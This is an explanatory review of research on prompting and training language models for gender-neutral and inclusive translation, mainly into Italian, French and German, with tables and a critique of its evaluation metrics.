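| Rewording | Mi piace avere **persone amiche** intorno a me |
| New ending (asterisk) | Mi piace essere **circondat\* da\* mie\* amic\*** |
| New ending (schwa) | Mi piace essere **circondatə daɜ mieɜ amicɜ** |

The reworded version means roughly "I like to have people who are friends around me". Its "amiche" has a feminine ending only because it agrees with "persone" (people), which is grammatically feminine whatever the people's gender. German allows similar rewordings, such as replacing "die Rentner", a masculine word for pensioners, with "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement).

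Rewording a sentence to avoid gender needs only ordinary vocabulary, but there is no rule for choosing the right paraphrase. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators per language reword the same 200 sentences. The translators' solutions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

New endings keep the sentence structure and follow a fairly simple rule. But the resulting words rarely appear in training text, and the model has to change every word that agrees with the person while leaving the rest alone. Unusual characters may also change how the software splits a word into pieces, which Piergentili and colleagues suspect could make the output less fluent.

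Rewording hides gender, whereas a new ending can show openly that someone is neither a man nor a woman. Rewordings can also get long, which suits official documents better than conversation. Piergentili and colleagues add that some Italian words, such as those for family members, arguably can't be reworded.

### Asking GPT-4 to reword

Piergentili (2026), in *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, reports how well GPT-4 could word Italian translations to avoid specifying gender. The test sentences came from the European Parliament and gave no clue to anyone's gender. Italian speakers judged 200 translations for each prompt or system.

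When simply asked to translate, GPT-4 used only gendered forms in about 97% of sentences, as did the commercial services DeepL and Amazon Translate. The few neutral translations were mostly accidental. For example, "we have addressed" can be translated into Italian as "abbiamo affrontato", which avoids the masculine or feminine ending that "ci siamo occupati" needs.

A request for gender-neutral language with three worked samples raised the share of fully neutral translations to between 65% and 70%, and about 15% more were partly neutral. The researchers wrote the samples in three formats. One paired a gendered translation with a neutral one. The other two added reasoning steps for finding problem words, either in the English sentence or in a gendered Italian draft. Reasoning from the English did slightly worse than the other two formats, perhaps because it gave the model no gendered Italian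 text to correct.

Results were similar whether the samples used words common in the test, such as "politicians", or words that never appeared in it, such as "musicians", so GPT-4 had evidently learned more than a list of replacements.

With the best prompts, the judges found just over 60% of the fully or partly neutral translations acceptable. Since 80% to 85% of all translations were at least partly neutral, that amounts to about half of all translations. Some neutral translations changed the meaning. GPT-4 turned "rapporteur" into "chi ha redatto la relazione" (whoever wrote the report), although a rapporteur is responsible for a report and need not have written it. It also reduced "three actors in this field", meaning key players, to "tre persone" (three people).

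Every sentence in this test needed a neutral translation, so a model that neutralised everything would have got a perfect neutrality score. The test could not show whether GPT-4 would also have neutralised a sentence that specifies a gender, such as one about "her patients".

### Neutral only when the source is neutral

Savoldi and colleagues built a larger test, mGeNTE, to check this. It has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each of four language pairs: English to Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the sentences don't make anyone's gender clear, as in "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The other half contain a clue, such as the "he" in a sentence about a commissioner, and so call for a gendered translation. The researchers swapped genders in some of these so that men and women appear equally often.

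The full prompt had four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | The model is a translator who specialises in gender-neutral language |
| Rules | If the source indicates gender, write the label "GENDERED" and a gendered translation; otherwise write "NEUTRAL" and a neutral one |
| Guidelines | Use neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing; avoid the generic masculine, new endings and paired masculine and feminine forms |
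| Samples | Two gendered and two neutral translations |

The rules make neutrality depend on the source sentence, a condition that FairTranslate's prompts never stated explicitly. Savoldi and colleagues also tested the prompt without the role, without the guidelines, and without either. They started with ten open models and kept the five that translated well and followed the required format.

Because the model writes a label before it translates, the test can separate recognising an ambiguous source from producing a neutral translation. These are the scores for the labels, where 1 is perfect. Each is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

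| Model | Parameters | Four languages | Greek only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The models recognised most ambiguous sentences, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. They also translated sentences containing a gender clue into gendered forms with high accuracy.

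Neutral translations were much less reliable. The models almost always wrote a gendered translation after writing "GENDERED", but in many cases, fewer than half of the translations they labelled "NEUTRAL" were actually neutral. Only Qwen 2.5 in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German, matched their own labels more consistently. Savoldi and colleagues show these results only in charts.

The models' rankings also suggest that recognition and production are separate abilities. Llama 3.3 gave the best labels, but Qwen 2.5 wrote the most neutral translations. Phi 4 gave the worst labels in Greek but came second there in neutral translation.

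Piergentili found a similar gap in work with an Italian e-learning company on rewriting Italian text in gender-neutral language. Sorting sentences into gendered and neutral ones was substantially easier for the models than rewriting them.

### Why production is harder

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A label is a single choice between two options, but a translation counts as neutral only if every reference to a person in it is neutral, so one masculine adjective disqualifies the whole sentence.

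The number of words to neutralise differs between languages. Dividing the gendered words that Savoldi and colleagues marked in the ordinary translations of ambiguous sentences by the number of sentences gives 2.9 words per sentence in Italian, 2.6 in Spanish, 2.3 in Greek and 1.8 in German. Suppose a model neutralises each word with a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure), independently of the others. It would then get about

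0.8^1.8 ≈ 67% of German sentences and 0.8^2.9 ≈ 52% of Italian ones

fully neutral, with exactly the same skill at each word. Real words in a sentence depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide. But it fits the models' better results in German than in Italian.

The number of gendered words in a language doesn't explain why Spanish, which has almost as many as Italian, had better results. The models' translations into Greek were weaker in general. Savoldi and colleagues suggest another reason for the German results: inclusive language is more widespread in German and so probably more common in the training data.

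The prompt mattered far more for translations than for labels. Neutral translation worked best when the prompt included both the role and the guidelines and worst when it included neither, even though every prompt contained the rules and four samples. The larger models gained most from the role and guidelines. Without them, Llama 3.3 did no better than the small models.

### What the models took from the prompt

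Savoldi and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by working backwards through the network to score how much each piece of the prompt contributed to the output. They did this for Qwen 2.5, the best model at neutral translation, and counted how often each part of the prompt appeared among the ten highest scores.

The rules contributed most to the label, by a wide margin. The neutral sample translations, the guidelines and the rules contributed most to the translation. This fits the finding that removing the guidelines hurt the translations but hardly affected the labels.

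The "NEUTRAL" label made little difference to the translation that followed. It contributed about as much when Qwen 2.5 wrote a gendered translation as when it wrote a neutral one. Sant and colleagues had more success when the model wrote a line of reasoning before translating, but that line ended with the Spanish noun, which the model could copy, while "NEUTRAL" provides no wording to copy. Still, GPT-4's results in Italian are a reason for caution, because samples that spelled out the neutral phrase first did no better than samples with no reasoning.

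The scores measure how strongly a word affected the output but not in which direction, so a guideline that pushed the model towards a gendered form would count as much as one that pushed it away from one.

The analysis also raises doubts about how much the models' accurate labels show. When Qwen 2.5 correctly chose "NEUTRAL", the source sentence was rarely among the main contributors to that choice. When it chose "GENDERED", words such as "he" and "her" often were. Savoldi and colleagues infer that the model checks for such words and defaults to neutral if it finds none.

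That shortcut works well on mGeNTE. The researchers found many of the gendered sentences by searching for words such as "Mrs" and "him", and they edited sentences about several people so that everyone in a sentence needed the same treatment. The shortcut would fail on "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where the doctor is a woman and the nurse's gender is not given. The right translation is gendered for the doctor and neutral for the nurse, so neither label fits. High label scores therefore don't show that the models can work out whose gender is known.

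### New Italian endings in 2024

The neutral prompts above ruled out new endings, while Neo-GATE, the 2024 test by Piergentili and colleagues, asked for them. It covered two sets of endings, the asterisk and the schwa, and three kinds of sample:

| Format | Contents of each sample |
|---|---|
| Direct | English sentence, Italian with new endings |
| Binary | English sentence, masculine Italian, Italian with new endings |
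| Ternary | English sentence, masculine Italian, feminine Italian, Italian with new endings |

The prompts contained one, four or eight samples, or a written instruction with none.

The schwa was harder than the asterisk because it has different symbols for the singular ("ə") and the plural ("ɜ"). Given only the instruction, GPT-4 got 28.2% of all expected words right with the schwa and 42.6% with the asterisk. Eight binary samples raised the schwa figure to 58.8%, the best overall result in the study. GPT-4 could evidently learn the extra symbol from a few samples.

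Piergentili and colleagues measured misuse as

misuse = (words with a new ending − correct ones) / expected words.

Without samples, GPT-4's misuse was 45.8% with the asterisk and 72.8% with the schwa. For every 100 expected words, it therefore wrote about 88 asterisk words, 43 of them correct, and about 101 schwa words, 28 of them correct.

This formula probably overstates the problem. It counts every new ending on a word that isn't in the reference translation, even if the word refers to a person and is a good synonym for the expected one. Many of the expected words never appeared in GPT-4's output, so many of the words counted as errors could have been synonyms. But many errors were real. For example, when translating "I hope the shaman can help us", Mixtral changed the verb "spero" (I hope) to "sperə", although the "-o" marks the first person, not gender.

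Misuse can also make a model look better than it is. Coverage is the share of expected words that appear in the output in any form, and accuracy is the share of those that have the right new ending. Mixtral's accuracy reached 90.2% in its best setting but fell as the model received more samples, while its coverage rose. Piergentili and colleagues think that with one sample, the model put new endings almost everywhere and got some of the right words by luck.

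Without samples, Tower wrote none of the new endings, possibly because its instruction-training data contained the schwa only three times, all in English text, and never contained the other two symbols. With samples, Tower generally did better than Llama 2, which is ten times its size, but neither was usable.

All four models are now long out of date, and Piergentili's 2026 thesis repeats their results without adding newer ones. The figures therefore reflect what prompting could do in early 2024 and probably understate what current models can do. Lardelli's paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026) examines how language models and conventional systems translate queer word forms.

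### Training instead of prompting

Further training is the main alternative to a prompt, and in one comparison it seems to work far better. In *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), GPT-4 used a neutral pronoun in 2.5% of test sentences where stereotypes might influence the choice. A small translation model, mBART, did so in 93.4% after training on similar sentences.

The comparison covers translation in the opposite direction, into English from Persian, Turkish, Indonesian, Finnish, Estonian and Azerbaijani, which have one pronoun for "he" and "she". In one example, a Turkish text introduces Sally and Adam as rivals and adds that "o" (he or she) runs faster. GPT-4 wrote "He runs faster", but the correct answer in the dataset is "One runs faster".

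These are the pronouns in such sentences, in percent. The remaining translations had another pronoun, none, or missing text:

| Pronoun | GPT-4 | mBART before training | mBART after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 62.4 | 51.3 | 3.3 |
| "she" | 17.6 | 35.1 | 2.4 |
| "they" | 14.9 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| "one" | 2.5 | 0.7 | 93.4 |

The 2.5% includes only uses of "one". Zahraei and Emami chose that word because "they" can also be plural, and they treat "they" as referring to both people. But some of GPT-4's uses of "they" may have been singular. If all of them were, its neutral share would be 17.4%, still far below the trained mBART's.

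A more serious problem is that Zahraei and Emami report no prompt for GPT-4's translations, and nothing indicates that they asked for neutrality. mBART was trained on sentences that used "one" as the right answer, but GPT-4 may never have been told to use it. In Piergentili's Italian experiments, the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from almost no neutral translations to at least 65% when the prompt asked for them and gave examples. GPT-4's 2.5% therefore reflects its default behavior rather than what it could do with a suitable prompt.

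The training result is still impressive, because mBART learned both a neutral form and when to use it, even in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training data. In some of the dataset's sentences, the context indicates the right pronoun. For example, if Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music, the one who wants to be a professional athlete is presumably Isabella, so the pronoun should be "she". The trained mBART wrote the neutral "one" in only 3.9% of such sentences. Averaged over the six languages, it chose the right pronoun in about 79% of them, up from 42% before training, though GPT-4 reached 88%.

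But this solution works only because each sentence mentions two people, so "one" can mean "one of the two". It can't replace "he" in a text about a single doctor. The training also slightly lowered mBART's general translation quality in all six languages.

### Choosing a convention

A prompt has to specify one convention, and advocates of inclusive language disagree about which is best. Savoldi and colleagues told their models to avoid new endings and paired forms. FairTranslate asked for new forms, and Wróblewska and Żuk wanted Polish text to name women alongside men. A translation that fully meets one of these standards can therefore fail another.

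There are reasonable arguments for both neutral rewording and new gender-neutral forms. International institutions endorse neutral rewording, and readers understand it without explanation. But avoiding gender altogether may be a poor substitute for acknowledging a non-binary person, which the new forms do. Piergentili and colleagues report that the use and acceptance of these forms are rising, but people still use them mostly informally and within LGBT+ communities.

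Even a user who has decided on new endings faces further choices. Italian writers have proposed the schwa, the letter "u" and the asterisk, and supporters of the schwa don't agree on the plural word for "the". No published guide covered every word that Neo-GATE needed, so Piergentili and colleagues worked out the missing forms by analogy. In a keynote abstract for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, the linguist Sofie Decock groups French with Dutch and Norwegian as languages whose gender-neutral pronouns are recent and only partly codified.

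Rewording doesn't require a choice between competing symbols, but readers still disagree about the results. In Piergentili's Italian study, the judges almost always agreed on whether a translation was neutral (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on whether it was acceptable was only 0.48, on a different measure. For instance, they split over a translation that rendered "journalists" as "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo" (people working in journalism). Two found the repeated "persone" clumsy, and the third objected that not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist.

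Piergentili concludes that a system could offer several neutral versions and let the user choose. Software could also leave the choice of new endings until after translation. Piergentili and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues trained translation models to write placeholders for gendered articles and endings, which a program could then replace with the preferred forms. Neo-GATE's reference translations also use placeholders, so researchers can score any set of Italian endings. A prompt could ask for placeholders too, though a model that puts an asterisk on "spero" would presumably also put a placeholder there.

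## Do the gains hold in larger, newer and reasoning models?

The largest model tested in FairTranslate has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The paper's low counts of inclusive French may therefore reflect the models of that time rather than a limit of prompting.

### Model size in FairTranslate

The experiment is a weak test of size because its four models come from three companies and differ in training as well as size. Its smallest model wrote more inclusive sentences than two of the larger ones. Training can also change the results among models of the same size, as it did in Manna and colleagues' comparison of three 7-billion-parameter models.

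The closest comparison of model size is between Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.3-70B, though they belong to different releases. With the linguistic instruction alone, they wrote almost the same number of inclusive sentences. The larger model did clearly better only when the prompt contained the moral sentence, and with the combined instruction it wrote about twice as many inclusive sentences as the smaller one. This suggests that the larger model was more responsive to the moral aim, rather than better at producing the inclusive French forms.

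The larger model's advantage did not extend to feminine job titles or to sentences where "they" was far from the occupation. The instructions made feminine titles rarer in the larger model's translations but slightly more common in the smaller model's.

Size also has an effect without any instruction. These are Jourdan and colleagues' BLEU scores for the plain request:

| Version of the sentence | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.3-70B | Difference |
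|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 46.18 | 55.86 | 9.68 |
| Female | 43.73 | 51.44 | 7.71 |
| Inclusive | 37.53 | 45.27 | 7.74 |

The larger model translated all three versions better, but the male versions gained most, so their lead over the other two widened. BLEU may account for part of this, because a wrong ending breaks up more matching word sequences when the rest of the sentence is close to the reference, so the same gender error lowers the score of a better translation more. The male versions also gained most in COMET, though the differences are smaller (1.50 points, compared with 1.24 for female versions and 1.19 for inclusive ones).

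### Moral instructions in larger English-language models

Earlier research in English gives a reason to expect larger models to respond more to moral instructions. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models from the AI company Anthropic with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them all with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It had used the same feedback for every size, so the tests isolate the effect of size much better than FairTranslate does.

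In one experiment, the models put "his", "her" or "their" in the gap in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour". The researchers then correlated the probability of a feminine pronoun with the share of women in each job in the United States, across 60 occupations. A correlation of 1 means the pronouns follow the employment figures exactly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

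With no instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. Asking the models to avoid bias and gender stereotyping lowered it only in those with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also reasoned about how to avoid stereotypes, the correlation fell close to 0. When the model was instead given the percentage of women in each job and asked to match it, the correlation rose close to 1.

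The largest model reached zero mainly by using "their", although the instruction named no pronoun. When it used a gendered pronoun, it used the masculine and the feminine about equally often. A moral aim was therefore enough to produce a neutral solution. But "their" is a common English word, whereas a French translation needs rare forms such as "ce.tte" and has to repeat them wherever the grammar requires agreement.

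A model can show zero correlation and still default to masculine pronouns. If it gave "her" a 10% probability for every occupation, the correlation would be zero because its pronouns would be equally masculine for nurses and mechanics. Ganguli and colleagues had to look at the pronouns themselves to rule this out for their largest model.

Their second experiment used BBQ, the multiple-choice questions that lack the information needed to pick a person. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut the bias score by about 43%, and instruction and reasoning together cut it by about 84%. The instruction helped larger models more, but they also had more bias to reduce. Models below 22 billion parameters had a bias score near zero without the instruction, so it could hardly have lowered their score. The pronoun test is better evidence for a threshold, because the small models were as stereotyped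 as the large ones on that test.

The third experiment shows that a moral instruction can overcorrect. The models advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a course. With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one with the same record. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better, but the instruction asked for decisions "in no way based on" race.

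Ganguli and colleagues attribute the effect to two abilities that models gain as they get larger: following instructions and recognizing what people mean by bias, which they learn from text. They suspect Zhao and colleagues' ethical advice failed mainly because RoBERTa-large had only 345 million parameters and no training on human feedback.

None of these experiments tested translation, and all were in American English. Ganguli and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to other languages if a model follows instructions reliably and its training text contains the relevant moral concepts. A model could meet both conditions and still fail to recognise a singular "they" or form an inclusive French participle.

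### Challenges to the moral effect

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) soon questioned the 22-billion-parameter threshold in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*. They repeated the pronoun test and parts of BBQ on models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion, became less biased when asked to, and on BBQ it outperformed versions of Llama 2 up to 18 times its size. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training. The experiment shows that a small model can respond to a moral instruction, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of training because the models, like those in FairTranslate, come from several families.

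They also compared three instructions: to answer without bias or gender stereotyping, to avoid stereotypes about a given occupation, and to use the pronoun "they". With the third, every model of at least 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score, because an answer counted as fair only if it began with "they", "their" or "them". The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, came close to that score with the second instruction, so naming the pronoun helped the smaller models more.

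FairTranslate's linguistic instruction also names the forms, but with a condition. The model had to write a whole sentence in which several words agree, rather than a single pronoun.

Another prompt told the models to give a biased answer. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 became more biased on every test, so they would have followed an instruction in either direction. Phi-3 became fairer on the pronoun test, which Liu and colleagues again attribute to its safety training. But this also means that an improvement after a moral instruction doesn't prove that the model acted on the instruction's meaning, because it might have improved after the opposite instruction too.

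FairTranslate's results fit neither threshold. Gemma2-2B is below both, but it wrote more inclusive forms when the moral sentence was added. The output of Mistral-7B, which is above the lower threshold, hardly changed with any prompt.

Other critics accept that moral instructions change the output but doubt that they do more. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that an abstract request such as "please do not be biased" only gives the model a context that makes a moral answer more likely, without a matching change in its internal states. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) adds that models use outside feedback poorly when they correct themselves. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the effect as superficial but real, and asks why it works.

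*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of moral instructions to shortcuts that models learn from the wording of their training examples. If this explanation is right, a moral instruction may work well on sentences that resemble those examples and fail on others, which could include legal German or a technical manual in French. The study did not cover translation, however.

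*Self-Debias* (2026) reports that generic prompts asking a model to correct an answer it had already given did not repair the biased reasoning, and lowered performance below that of the uncorrected answers. This finding doesn't apply directly to FairTranslate's instructions, which come before the translation, but it is a reason for caution about asking a model to "remove the bias" from a finished translation.

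### A reasoning model translating into German

Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence from translation in *Reasoning About Gender*, which compares two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 answers straight away, while DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length first. Both models translated 272 Italian sentences, adapted from legal and administrative texts, into the German of South Tyrol, a bilingual region of Italy.

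Each sentence has a focus word, a reference to people that the researchers worded in one of 12 ways. In 140 sentences, the focus word explicitly covers men and women, as in "il lavoratore o la lavoratrice" (the male or female worker). In the other 132, it is non-binary, for example a collective noun or a word ending in an asterisk or a schwa. The prompt read "You must produce a non-binary translation, eliminating all references to gender!" and did not suggest any German forms.

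A human evaluator, whose labels also served to check automatic judges, classified the German wording of each focus word:

| German wording | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Masculine and feminine together | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| One gender only, or incoherent | 22.4% | 10.3% |

Di Natale and colleagues count only the last row as failures, although the middle row also falls short of what the prompt asked for. The rise in non-binary wording, from 138 focus words to 203, is too large to be due to chance.

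The gain from V3 to R1 depended on the Italian wording. For nouns with the same form for men and women, such as "paziente" (patient), the non-binary share rose from 36.7% to 80.0%. V3 often translated these with a German masculine. For words with a schwa, the share rose from 43.3% to 83.3%. For collective nouns such as "cittadinanza" (citizenry), it rose only from 80% to 84%, as many have neutral German equivalents and left little room for improvement. Each kind of wording has only 20 to 30 sentences, so one sentence can change these figures by three to five points.

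V3 most often departed from the prompt by staying close to the source. When the Italian named both men and women, V3 kept the pair in 40.7% of cases and R1 in 25.0%. For "il revisore o la revisora unica" (the sole male or female auditor), V3 wrote out both German forms in full, which is faithful to the Italian but doesn't follow the prompt. R1 followed the prompt by writing "die revisionsführende Person" (the person conducting the audit). Reasoning seems to have helped when a literal translation conflicted with the instruction.

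R1 was no more consistent within sentences than V3. When the focus word was non-binary, the rest of the sentence was too in 87.0% of cases for V3 and 85.7% for R1, a difference that was not statistically significant. R1 still produced more fully non-binary sentences because it got more focus words right. Multiplying the share of non-binary focus words by the consistency rate gives about 120 of 272 sentences for V3 (44%) and 174 for R1 (64%).

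Some of R1's errors show why agreement remains hard. It wrote "die Kandidat:in", which combines a feminine article with an inclusive noun. The consistent form is "der:die Kandidat:in". It also translated the Italian "tutt\*" (everyone) as "All\*", but the asterisk works differently in German. It separates the masculine part of a word from the feminine ending, and "All\*" has no ending after it.

The scoring was strict on some points. For example, both models translated "sportelli per la cittadinanza" (citizen service points) as "Bürgerservice", which the evaluator counted as masculine because it contains "Bürger" (male citizen). But "Bürgerservice" is an ordinary German word, and many German speakers would probably not notice a gender in it.

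These results show that a reasoning model followed a clear request more often, but FairTranslate requires more than that. Di Natale and colleagues asked for neutral wording in every sentence, so a model that neutralised everything would have scored perfectly. The models did not have to work out whom a pronoun refers to or decide whether "they" is singular. R1 did show a sign of judgement in one example, where it kept the distinction between maternity and paternity pay because a neutral term would have been wrong. V3 and R1 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

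### Three versions of GPT and a Korean novel

Yim (2025), in *Preserving Ambiguity*, followed one company's models across versions. The text was *Concerning My Daughter*, a Korean novel whose narrator refers to her daughter's partner, Lane, as "geu ae" (that child, or that person), an expression that reveals no gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each translated the 183 sentences that contain it into English, one at a time, with three prompts:

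- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
- The context prompt added that "geu ae" refers to "Lane, a woman".
- The "meta" prompt also gave the model the role of a literary translator with "deep sensitivity to gender identity" and told it to preserve ambiguity "where appropriate".

The table gives the share of references to Lane that reveal no gender, calculated from Yim's counts. The share is 50% in the published human translation.

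| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 66% | 73% |
| Context | 25% | 43% | 21% |
| Meta | 27% | 45% | 42% |

The versions differ most clearly in how they respond to the meta prompt. Compared with the context prompt, the meta prompt raised the ungendered share by two or three points in the older models and by 21 points in GPT-4o. Yim concludes that the meta prompt worked best with the advanced versions, because it brought GPT-4 and GPT-4o close to the human translator's balance.

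The plain prompt, however, did better in every version for a user who wants to keep Lane's gender open. The statement that Lane is a woman produced most of the gendered wording, and the request for ambiguity then removed some of it. No prompt included the translator's role and the request for ambiguity without also specifying Lane's gender, so the experiment doesn't show what those instructions can do on their own.

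Most ungendered references under the meta prompt are the name "Lane" (100 of 116 in GPT-4o), which the prompt supplied. Repeating a name is a legitimate way to avoid a pronoun, and the human translator did it 110 times. But it is much easier than producing an inclusive form in French, where the adjectives and participles around a name can still reveal a gender.

Yim also warns that newer versions may be less inclusive, citing two sentences in which GPT-3.5 used "they" and a newer model used a gendered word. In the full counts for the plain prompt, GPT-4 was less inclusive than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o was more inclusive than either. GPT-3.5 used 26 ungendered pronouns, GPT-4 used 19 and GPT-4o used 51. Masculine references to Lane rose from 15 with GPT-3.5 to 32 with GPT-4, then fell to 10 with GPT-4o. Yim ran each prompt only once, at a setting that makes the output vary, so small differences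 between versions may not recur.

### Evidence on current models

No published study appears to have tested FairTranslate's instructions on the leading models of late 2026. The results above come from older models and may not hold for current ones. Some newer studies address parts of the question.

*HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, includes translation into seven languages with the WinoMT method. It compares models rather than instructions. Bias scores, where lower is better, ranged across languages from 0.224 to 0.272 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.283 to 0.387 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The Llama models often scored two to three times as high as the best model. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did best in most languages, despite being small. This agrees with Di Natale and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps, but WinoMT covers only men and women.

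Models have also become much better at recognising a singular "they", which is where FairTranslate's models most often failed. Hartmann's first test of GPT-3 on this, in 2022, gave disappointing results. By late 2024, a version of Claude Sonnet exceeded 80% in both precision and recall on the same data, and the best model in the 2026 study made few mistakes. A current model would therefore probably write "ils" for one person less often than Llama3.1-8B did, though nobody has measured this in translation.

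Newer models differ in their gender bias, so it is risky to generalise from one to another. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten recent models on which gender they attribute to stereotyped phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed feminine-stereotyped phrases to the opposite gender far more often than masculine-stereotyped ones (0.311 against 0.013). Mistral Small 4 did the reverse, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. The study did not test translation, but an instruction that corrects one model's bias could be useless or harmful in a model with the opposite bias.

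A more capable model might even produce fewer inclusive forms under FairTranslate's linguistic instruction, because a model that follows instructions more strictly could write "il" every time if it doesn't treat an English "they" as an explicit request. To find out whether newer models are better at inclusive translation, researchers would need to run the original prompts alongside one that states plainly when to use the inclusive forms.

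## What do the instructions cost, and how far can the scores be trusted?

An instruction about gender can also change the rest of a translation. To measure this, Jourdan and colleagues compared each output with its French reference, using BLEU for matching words and COMET for matching meaning. The table gives the BLEU score for the plain request and the change in points under each instruction, calculated from their results:

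| Model | Version | Baseline score | Moral | Linguistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Female | 42.34 | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Gemma2-2B | Male | 45.37 | −0.34 | −0.98 | −0.67 |
| Gemma2-2B | Inclusive | 36.65 | +0.68 | +1.05 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Female | 38.94 | −1.51 | −2.16 | −2.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Male | 41.36 | −0.74 | −0.55 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Inclusive | 33.77 | −0.65 | −0.29 | −1.55 |
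| Llama3.1-8B | Female | 43.73 | −1.70 | −0.77 | −0.91 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Male | 46.18 | −0.69 | −1.50 | −0.94 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Inclusive | 37.53 | +0.23 | −0.55 | +0.73 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Female | 51.44 | −6.42 | −0.04 | −0.87 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Male | 55.86 | −5.46 | −0.54 | −0.59 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Inclusive | 45.27 | −1.40 | +0.01 | +0.67 |

Every instruction lowered the female and male scores in every model. Most of these losses were small, with 16 of the 24 below one point. The inclusive scores rose under every instruction in Gemma2-2B and fell under every instruction in Mistral-7B.

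The largest BLEU loss by far is Llama3.3-70B's under the moral instruction: 6.42 points for female versions, 5.46 for male ones and 1.40 for inclusive ones. Its COMET scores fell by 2.17, 2.15 and 0.64 points. No other female or male COMET score fell by as much as one point. The combined instruction contains the same moral sentence, but with it this model's BLEU scores fell by less than one point for female and male versions and rose slightly for inclusive ones.

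### Did the gaps between genders narrow?

Averaged over the four models, male versions lost more points than female ones only under the linguistic instruction (0.89 against 0.80). Female versions lost more under both the moral instruction (2.48 against 1.81) and the combined instruction (1.15 against 1.07). Jourdan and colleagues nevertheless write that male scores fell more steeply than female ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

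The COMET results are similar. The moral instruction widened the BLEU gap in three of the four models and the COMET gap in all four. The combined instruction narrowed the COMET gap in two models and widened it in the other two.

The gap between male and inclusive versions did narrow, in every model and under every instruction. But it can narrow because the inclusive score rises or because the male score falls. The table separates the two for the combined instruction:

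| Model | Gap, baseline | Gap, combined | Narrowing | Due to lower male score | Due to higher inclusive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 8.72 | 7.62 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.59 | 7.07 | 0.52 | 2.07 | −1.55 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.65 | 6.98 | 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 10.59 | 9.33 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

In the three models that began to use inclusive forms, a little over half of the narrowing of the gap came from lower male scores. In Mistral-7B, all of it came from lower male scores, because the inclusive translations also got worse. The gap narrowed most in Llama3.3-70B under the moral instruction, from 10.59 points to 6.53, but the scores for all three versions fell. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of fairer translation unless the inclusive score has risen.

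### What a BLEU point measures

BLEU checks how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the output also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root (leaving aside a penalty for short outputs). Take the reference "Une ingénieure travaille dans cette usine" (an engineer, a woman, works in this factory) and an output that begins "Un ingénieur" and is otherwise identical. Two of the six words are wrong, but they also spoil two of the five pairs, two of the four triples and two of the three longer runs:

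(4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.51.

Now add "depuis son ouverture au printemps dernier" (since it opened last spring) to both sentences. The gender error is the same, but the score rises:

(10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.81.

This helps explain why FairTranslate's long sentences have the highest BLEU scores. Under the plain request, they average 50.87, compared with 42.06 for the shorter sentences with a clue and 39.68 for the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous sentences score highest in COMET, however.

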